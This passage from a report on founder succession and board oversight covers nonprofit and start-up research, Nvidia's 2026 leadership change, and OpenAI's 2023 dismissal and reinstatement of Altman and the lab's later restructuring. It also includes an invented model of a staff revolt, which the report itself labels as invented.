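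The cases give more detail on how a founder can keep a role. Johann Koss, who built Right To Play, a children's charity based in Toronto, handed over to Kevin Frey in 2015. A written agreement, which they called the "Magna Carta", gave Frey authority over the staff, while Koss, now a board member, kept responsibility for funders and some strategic planning. If the two disagreed, the decision went to the board chair, then to a committee, then to the full board. They never needed the last two steps. Staff were confused when the two men sat side by side, so Koss eventually gave up his office.

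### What successors report

Stewart (2016), in *Exploring Nonprofit Executive Turnover*, interviewed 40 new nonprofit leaders. She took a random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits in large cities, found 441 that had changed executives, and contacted 100 with recent changes to get the interviews. Only four of the 40 had followed a founder, so her results mostly concern the replacement of ordinary executives. However, the interviewees' predecessors had served 10.6 years on average, and some had acquired a founder's standing.

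Many of the exits were not voluntary. Of the 38 that Stewart classified, boards dismissed ten executives, eight of them for wrongdoing. Another two retired involuntarily, and six left by mutual agreement with the board. Only five organisations had a succession plan. In 24 organisations, some staff left after the executive did, and one interviewee lost more than half of her staff.

Staff turnover was lower where the outgoing executive kept a role, which supports Bridgespan's conclusion. It was also lower where the executive had left for a happy reason or got on well with the successor. These conditions presumably go together. Nine of the forty predecessors remained involved. Five interviewees described predecessors who had manoeuvred to stay involved, some of whom consulted staff behind the successor's back, sat on the board or criticised the new leader to employees. Another new executive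 discovered early on that the organisation owed $4 million because the government had overpaid it under his predecessor, who was much loved and still sat on the board. Five years later, the new executive was struggling to meet payroll. He thought boards don't tell candidates everything because they might then fail to recruit anyone.

Stewart also found that organisations with an executive team, meaning more than one paid leader, were more likely to have dismissed their executive. She suggests such a team gives the board confidence to act. The sample is small and she ran many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. The link makes sense, though, because a board can more easily dismiss someone if another person already knows how to run the organisation.

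### Lingering influence in Japan

*Conditions for Eliminating or Mitigating Founder's Syndrome in Nonprofit Organizations* (Yokoyama and Togo, 2024) summarises a questionnaire survey of 547 Japanese nonprofits that Yokoyama had analysed with other colleagues. The founder's remaining influence had the strongest negative effect on how the organisation did after the handover. The analysis tested five groups of factors, including the successor's experience, succession planning and the work of the board. A further analysis of the same data measured results by whether revenue rose, staff motivation improved and the organisation came closer to its mission.

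This result does not necessarily contradict Bridgespan's, because the two studies measured different things. Bridgespan asked whether the founder held a post after the transition. The Japanese survey measured how much influence the founder still had, which could be greatest where the founder held no post but kept telling people what to do. That influence may also be a result of an organisation's struggles rather than their cause, since staff in a struggling organisation may keep turning to the founder for help. Even so, the two results are reasonably consistent if a defined role does less harm than an undefined one.

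Researchers have had more trouble finding a remedy. Yokoyama and Togo write that the further analysis found no significant results for the two usual recommendations, better management structures and a working board, although its own summary had credited a clearer division of labour. They therefore studied one nonprofit, founded in 1998, whose third leader had taken over from a charismatic one. Current staff thought it was better governed than before. Yokoyama and Togo attribute this to the board, which stopped rubber-stamping the managers' decisions and began to work with them on strategy. However, they had chosen the case because it went well, and the nonprofit's revenue had shrunk.

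### Leaving the job and leaving the board

Founders advised to make a clean break are usually told to give up both their work at the organisation and their board seat. The evidence is stronger for giving up the board seat.

Respondents to the Bridgespan survey said that founders who became advisers or consultants had a positive effect on fundraising in 96 per cent of cases, against 82 per cent for founders who joined the board. Advisers also did better as ambassadors for the organisation (92 against 74 per cent) and as mentors to the successor (75 against 58 per cent). Board members did better only in setting strategy (74 against 67 per cent). The survey's percentages imply that only about 26 founders had joined the board and about 40 had become advisers, so a few different answers would change these figures noticeably.

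Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, became its board chair when she stepped down as leader, partly to mentor her successors. "I shouldn't have been the board chair," she told Tuomala and colleagues. The organisation needed a chair who could assert herself, but when Kopp did so she risked looking like an overbearing founder. Being her successors' boss also made it harder to mentor them.

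A founder with a board seat helps decide whether the successor keeps the job and can vote on rules that limit the founder's own influence. An adviser has neither power but can offer nearly everything Bridgespan's respondents valued. So the most defensible arrangement is probably a written advisory role, with an end date and no vote, under a successor who can end it early. None of these studies tested that arrangement against the alternatives, and a founder who raises most of the money will have influence in any role. That problem is especially acute for AI safety nonprofits with one or two main donors.

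### How often boards replace start-up founders

Founders of companies that raise outside money often have less choice about leaving. Tuomala and colleagues open their article by saying that boards force out four out of five start-up founders, a claim others have repeated in different versions. Their source is *The founder's dilemma* (2008), a Harvard Business Review article by Noam Wasserman, then a professor at Harvard Business School.

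Wasserman analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year 40 per cent still were, and fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering. *The Founder's Dilemma* also states that four out of five entrepreneurs "are forced to step down from the CEO's post".

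The 80 per cent figure almost certainly refers to founders who stepped down, not to all founders. In a 2012 talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman showed that half of founders had given up the post within a little more than four years of founding, and that the board had started 73 per cent of those changes. On these figures, boards had pushed out a little over a third of all founders by that point.

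"Forced out" is also too strong. Wasserman counted founders who lost the chief executive's job, and his 2003 paper, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, notes that many of them stay in the firm under their successor. Another limit is that the figures apply to companies with outside investors. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* cites earlier research in which founders backed by venture capital lost the post at markedly higher rates than other founders. Founders who run a business on its own revenue have no outside investors who could replace them.

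### Why success costs founders the job

Wasserman's 2003 paper followed 202 Internet firms and used event-history analysis to estimate how the chance of a founder being replaced changed after other events. The chance jumped when a firm finished developing its product and again each time it raised money from outside investors. Because both events are signs of success, Wasserman called this pattern the paradox of entrepreneurial success.

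Wasserman gives two reasons why successful founders are replaced. A founder who was good at building the product may lack the skills to sell it and run a larger company. Each round of funding also brings in investors who want a say on the board, and by the third round 52 per cent of founders were no longer chief executive. Successful founders are the hardest to dismiss. A failing founder can see why the board wants a change, but one who has just finished the product and won over investors is, in Wasserman's words, "the last person who is going to be open to that message". Employees the founder hired may well take the founder's side.

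The effect may be weaker in highly technical companies. Wasserman's 2003 sample came from one industry. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) studied several and found that founders were more likely to keep the post when the top management team had more specialised technical knowledge. An AI lab's top managers have a great deal of this knowledge, so its founder may be less likely to lose the post than Wasserman's rates suggest.

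Founders can also protect themselves by refusing to give up control. Wasserman called this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who part with more equity tend to build more valuable companies, but in most cases someone else ends up running them. He later tested the idea on 6,130 American start-ups in *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2015) and found that those their founders still controlled were worth less. This doesn't prove that founder control lowers value. Investors compete to buy into the most promising companies and ask for board seats when they do, so a company's promise could explain both its high value and its founder's loss of control.

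Studies of what happens after a founder leaves also disagree. In *The impact of founder-CEO succession on IPO survival*, Honjo, Ikeda and Kurihara examined about 1,200 companies on Japan's junior stock markets. They found that companies led by their founders were less likely to leave the market, through failure or a buyout, than those led by successors. But companies in trouble are more likely to change leaders, and a buyout can be a good result for shareholders. In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) studied American magazines founded between 1741 and 1861 and found that the effect of a founder's departure on a magazine's risk of closing depended strongly on the founder's ideological zeal. Averages from ordinary start-ups may therefore not apply to organisations whose staff joined for a cause.

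### An unplanned exit at Nvidia

Most of these studies cover small or medium-sized organisations. The largest recent case is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced the co-founder's resignation as president, chief executive and director on November 12, 2026, after a two-week scandal over spying and affairs.

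Nvidia's board made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive while she kept her existing job. It also appointed Harvey Jones as the company's first chair and began looking for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company. Two days later the directors were still choosing a firm to run the search, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). Nvidia evidently had someone who could take over temporarily, but apparently had not agreed on a permanent successor.

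Huang said he was willing to come back if the board thought it best for shareholders and employees. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board rules out Huang return and searches for new CEO* (2026) reports that the directors had accepted his resignation unanimously and would not reinstate him. So the board refused a famous founder's offer to return, at least through November 18. Since Jones described the resignation as voluntary, however, it is unclear whether the directors would have dismissed Huang if he had refused to go.

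## The power to dismiss the founder: OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and chief executive who wanted to stay. This was harder than what Nvidia's board had to do, which was to refuse a founder who had already resigned. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Much more evidence about those days has come out since, largely through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk lost the suit in May 2026.

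### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. The founders and first funders included Altman, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the founders chose this form partly to keep control of the technology without a duty to maximise profit. Under the certificate of incorporation, the technology was to "benefit the public", though, as with other charities, usually only the directors or the state attorney general could sue to enforce that purpose.

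By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it created a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit and moved most of its employees there. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes, but the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI kept this arrangement until a recapitalisation in October 2025.

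The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their stakes as a result. The documents carried this warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman took no equity, which put off some investors, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023).

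*Non-profit motives* explains that the nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove directors, so the board answered only to itself. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023 but had no board seat.

On paper, OpenAI was unusually accountable for a founder-led company. Its board could remove Altman, choose his successor and change the rules, and no investor could outvote it. But the directors had little information from anyone but him, and nobody had tested whether staff and funders would obey them.

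### How the board shrank to six

OpenAI had eight directors in March 2019 and nine at the start of 2023, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which pieces together the membership from OpenAI's website and tax filings. Three of the nine left during 2023: Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Hoffman said publicly that he left to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded another AI company. Semafor reports that Altman had insisted on his departure and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it.

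Nobody replaced them, although Altman had been trying to add directors. The six remaining directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no equity. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

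These departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever and the three independents were a majority on a board of six but would have been one vote short on a board of nine. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Altman had pushed out a director with the stature to defend him, and that mistake helped give the board the power to dismiss him. The board's design did not guarantee that it would have had that power a year earlier.

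### What the directors knew

The directors got most of their information about the company from the man they were supposed to supervise, so they had less power in practice than on paper. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

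The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives the fullest account, drawing on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), published by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells it. Staff could once meet directors at regular office hours, but these stopped during the pandemic. The board then relied on Altman's reports and on people the directors happened to know.

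That changed when senior executives began to complain. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's later testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever went to the directors with similar concerns. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing him after twelve months. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the trouble would continue.

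A dispute over a research paper then gave the directors an example involving their own board. Toner had co-written a paper that compared AI companies and noted that the launch of ChatGPT had added to competitive pressure in the industry. Altman objected to such criticism from a director. In Hao's account, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. When Sutskever checked, that director denied it and had not yet read the paper.

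The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman. Sutskever testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The memo had a serious weakness in that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people they concerned. One claim was that Altman had misrepresented whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had never known firsthand whether the review took place or what Altman thought of it. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo had named people the board might want to talk to, but he did not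 know whether anyone had talked to them.

The board received many of these complaints at once from two executives and had to decide quickly whether to trust them. With its own regular channels for information, it could have tested such complaints over months.

### The five days

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Murati of their decision by video and asked her to become interim chief executive. Almost nobody else knew of the decision. Murati accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to other executives and to Microsoft.

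On Friday, Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, joined a video call where Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. The announcement, OpenAI (2023), stated that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board no longer had confidence in him. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. He resigned the same day. At a meeting about two hours after the announcement, staff asked whether a particular event had led to the decision, and Sutskever said he could not give details.

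By Saturday, executives were negotiating for Altman's return and the board's resignation. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft was preparing for a collapse. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours the company had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues (The American Bazaar).

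Sutskever remembered a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and letting Anthropic's leaders take over. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more favourable. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch and its second interim chief executive in three days. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. So he knew no more than the staff about why the board had fired Altman.

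On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at the company. The same day, OpenAI employees sent the board an open letter demanding that it reinstate both men, appoint new independent directors and resign. Otherwise, the employees wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

The number of signatures rose through the day:

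| Time on Monday | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Early reports | more than 500 |
| 5:10 pm, New York time | 738 |
| End of the day | 747 of about 770 employees |

The first figure comes from InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the second from *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* and the last from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The final count was 97 per cent of the company. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signatory worked there, but nobody has seriously disputed the scale. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also signed.

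Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return with a new board of three. Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. The old board's main achievement in the settlement was keeping Altman and Brockman off the new board at first.

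Microsoft still had no board seat, but it influenced who got one. California Insider reports that at the trial, Nadella acknowledged messages in which he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others.

### What the outside review settled

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI has released only a summary of the review to the public. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was the failure to tell the public what really took place.

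According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement gave its reasons accurately. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. But it also found that the board had moved quickly, without telling key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

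That last finding concerns whether the board was obliged to dismiss its chief executive, and a board may be entitled to do so without being obliged to. Most dismissals are of this kind. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may discharge a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information would be unacceptable. Even without his testimony, the review leaves little doubt that the directors had the legal right to act as they did, but they lost because the dismissal depended on people who could refuse to accept it.

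### A model of the staff revolt

A simple model shows how a few changes in circumstances can turn a workforce that would stay into one that would leave. Suppose each employee holds equity that will be worth *V* if the company survives and nothing if it collapses. The chance of survival is 1 − *x*, where *x* is the share of the other employees who leave. Salaries are the same everywhere, and another employer offers a joining package worth *w*. An employee stays if

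*V*(1 − *x*) > *w*.

The two sides are equal at the tipping point, *x* = 1 − *w*/*V*. Employees who expect a smaller share of their colleagues to leave will stay, and those who expect a larger share to leave will go too.

In an invented example, an employee's equity is worth $3 million if the company survives, and the outside package is worth $1.8 million. If the chance of survival falls in proportion to the share of employees who leave, the tipping point is 40 per cent leaving. If everyone expects the others to stay, staying is worth $3 million and nobody leaves. If everyone expects half of the others to leave, staying is worth only $1.5 million, so everyone leaves. The equity is then worthless, and nobody gains by going back alone. Both outcomes are stable, although each employee would be $1.2 million better off if they all stayed.

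The table shows how the tipping point moves. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Equity if the company survives (*V*) | Outside package (*w*) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job offers | $3 million | $0.6 million | 80% |
| A rich company offers to hire everyone | $3 million | $1.8 million | 40% |
| The founder's dismissal also lowers the value of the equity | $2 million | $1.8 million | 10% |

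Suppose that 15 per cent of employees would follow the founder anywhere. In the first two situations the other employees stay, but in the third the 15 per cent are enough to make them leave too. A founder with a fairly small group of devoted followers can therefore cause the whole staff to leave if the others have valuable equity that depends on him and somewhere good to go.

An open letter let OpenAI's employees show that they were prepared to leave without leaving. Signing carried little risk, but each new signature raised everyone's estimate of how many would go. By Monday afternoon, anyone who had not signed had good reason to expect nearly all their colleagues to leave. The signatories also asked for something better than either stable outcome in the model, since bringing Altman back would restore the value of their equity and keep everyone together.

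The board had to decide whether to believe the threat and what would follow if it came true. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her position is coherent for a charity meant to keep a dangerous technology safe, though many people found it shocking. If the staff had scattered, the work might at least have slowed down.

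Microsoft's offer undermined that position, because even a director willing to see OpenAI collapse had no reason to prefer that its staff carry on together under Altman at a company the nonprofit did not control. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible.

The model is crude because it ignores that employees held different amounts of equity and that losing a tenth of a lab's staff matters more if they are its best researchers. It also cannot be used to infer anyone's motive, because attachment to the founder has the same effect in the formula as a larger pay package from the company he has joined.

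### Weighing the explanations

The board's silence is the explanation with the most evidence. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and Sutskever said it had rushed because it was inexperienced. Silence would also have affected what employees expected, because they heard little from the directors and a good deal from Altman, Brockman and each other, most of it suggesting that people would leave.

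The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote. They had four of the six votes, so if Altman had persuaded one of them to switch, the vote would have been tied. But secrecy also kept them from preparing the staff, the investors or Microsoft. Their silence after Friday, when Altman already knew, is harder to defend, though they may have wanted to protect Murati and Sutskever, who still worked at OpenAI. At Nvidia in 2026, by contrast, the scandal had been public for two weeks before Jensen Huang resigned, so employees already had some idea why he was going.

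A fuller explanation might still not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the case against Altman and knew it better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and called it a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. As the model predicts, they preferred a leader they distrusted to a company without staff. Their signatures also show that not all 747 people who signed did so out of confidence in Altman.

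Many employees had an immediate financial reason to want the dismissal reversed. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, compared with $29 billion earlier in the year. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, reported that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed the following month. After Altman returned, the sale was going ahead again, with potentially $1 billion or more of stock changing hands, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. The sale eventually closed at the planned valuation.

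The timing fits this explanation very well, but nobody surveyed the people who signed. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. An employee who was counting on the sale to buy a house would have found it hard to separate the company's fate from that of the money.

Microsoft's influence was probably decisive, although it did not start the revolt. Executives were already negotiating for Altman's return on Saturday, two days before Microsoft's public offer. Good researchers could easily have found other jobs, and Salesforce offered to match the pay of any who resigned (Fortune, 2023). But leaving for a dozen different employers would have broken up the teams, and Microsoft offered to keep them together under the same leaders.

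Microsoft could also give the staff resources to work with. Staff who leave a lab normally lose its models and computers, but Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used. According to Hao's book, it also had access to GPT-3's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Microsoft, which was offering to hire the staff, therefore already had much of what would normally have tied them to the nonprofit.

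Personal loyalty is the hardest factor to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes a post in which Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Some colleagues surely felt the same way from the start. Altman had also raised the money for their research, so an employee could want him back out of gratitude or ambition, or because she doubted that anyone else could fund the next model. Weber's remark that staff support a chief most firmly when their own income depends on him seems to fit OpenAI well.

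The most likely explanation combines these factors. A loyal group resisted at once, the share sale gave others a reason to join them, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible. The board could not have changed the loyalty or the equity in a weekend, but it could have explained itself sooner. Before announcing anything, it could also have sought Microsoft's agreement not to hire the staff, or at least to wait. It might have failed anyway, since Microsoft had a strong interest in keeping Altman away from competitors. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

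### Would different rules have helped?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as a failure of design. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies gradually drop their social commitments. Companies drift because directors fear a takeover by a bidder who promises higher profits, and because they often believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the company's value. The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, which OpenAI did very thoroughly.

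According to the chapter, this defence was aimed at the wrong people. OpenAI had few traditional shareholders to fear. It had given large profit interests to its employees, whose labour it could not replace, and to Microsoft, whose computing power it could not replace. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but these groups could halt the company. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut off its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

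This account explains who won much better than what the fight was about. If WilmerHale was right, the directors did not dismiss Altman for putting profit ahead of safety, so the case is weak evidence of a drift towards profit. The chapter offers its account as a possible reading of events that outsiders may never fully understand. Its main point still holds, which is that a board that investors cannot remove may have to give way to its employees and its supplier.

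One proposal in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it causes accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has lost interest in the mission is a poor judge. Equity also tends to vest over about three years, while some of the dangers may not appear for decades. Another proposal is to raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, or through low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. A lab could then pay its staff in cash instead of shares. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy such debt, and people who take the risks seriously should not leave those risks to private arrangements.

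Paying employees in cash instead of equity could help or hurt the board. In the model above, equity keeps people in the company as long as they expect it to survive. Employees without equity would have had less reason to demand Altman's return, but also less to lose by following him to Microsoft. Cash pay would help the board only if a rival could not easily offer more, which is unlikely in this labour market. Labs could more usefully separate employees' wealth from the fate of one leader, for example by agreeing with investors in advance that a planned share sale will go ahead if the board replaces the chief executive. Investors would want a high price for that promise and might refuse it.

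In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and regard their unusual structures as full of conflicts. They prefer legislation, and propose amending corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. Under a universal rule, unlike a voluntary scheme, a careful lab would not lose investors or staff to competitors without a committee.

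Such a committee would have addressed the first weakness to appear at OpenAI. If safety staff had reported to it directly, directors would probably have heard about ChatGPT before the public did, and could have checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review without relying on screenshots. They might then have confronted Altman a year earlier over something specific. But a committee is made up of directors, and three of the four who dismissed Altman lost their seats within a week. To protect committee members, a law would also have to specify who can remove them and what an investor may offer the staff while a dismissal is in dispute.

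## Rebuilding the board's authority: OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

The three directors who took over OpenAI's board in November 2023 had to supervise Sam Altman, a chief executive whose staff had just forced out most of the directors who dismissed him. They also had to recruit the directors who would supervise him in the future. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished its review of his dismissal, so the settlement that reinstated him kept him off the board for less than four months.

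Three outsiders joined the board with Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, who later became one of OpenAI's most senior executives. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in summer 2024. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025, and Summers left that November. Of the six directors in office when the old board dismissed Altman, only he and D'Angelo are on the board now.

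The new board was more experienced than the old one and harder to caricature as a handful of academics and friends. But every director except D'Angelo had joined after seeing what happened to the people who dismissed Altman, and from March 2024 Altman had a vote on new directors.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Altman's dismissal and return set off the effort to restructure the company, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. That makes sense, since investors had just watched a charity's board nearly destroy their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan under which a new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would have kept some shares, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, and hired staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

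Two state attorneys general could object. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to advise her. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, worked with her.

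On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says she and Bonta prompted the reversal. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of its critics' arguments did not hold up under a fair account of the facts.

Musk may also have contributed to this change. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover, and described such powers as a common way to entrench founders. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates who had opposed the December plan, highlights this report in its *Statement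 on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If the campaign is right about the motive, the change that regulators count as their victory also suited the people running the company.

The recapitalisation closed on October 28, 2025. Whether it strengthened or weakened the nonprofit depends on what one compares it with, as this summary of Not For Private Gain's comparison shows:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
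|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

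OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern such systems, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded them. OpenAI could therefore have kept AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity. Under the new arrangement, Microsoft's rights include AGI. This was probably the biggest loss for a charity founded to look after AGI, though it attracted much less attention than the percentages.

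### What the foundation holds

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation initially held 26 per cent of the company's equity, but later fundraising had cut its stake to about 22.5 per cent by 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion when the recapitalisation closed, so a tenfold rise would take it to roughly $5 trillion.

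According to a tax filing covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. That total of about $167 billion makes it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025 and has approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months.

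The foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only the foundation holds. These shares give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights those shares carry. The foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares.

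The foundation can remove directors and, according to Not For Private Gain, so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against a removal, the others would need about 86 per cent of the remaining shares. Even then, the foundation would choose the replacements. So shareholders can put pressure on a director who puts the mission ahead of returns, but they cannot easily take over the board.

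A less obvious weakness is that almost all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. If halting a release cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the foundation's shares would lose about $7 billion at end-of-2025 values, roughly 170 times what it gave away that year. The warrant makes the problem worse because it pays out only if the company grows enormously within a fixed time. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias decisions towards speed. The directors would not bear these losses personally, but they could sincerely believe that a richer foundation will do more good, and so be reluctant to halt a release.

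### What the attorneys general required

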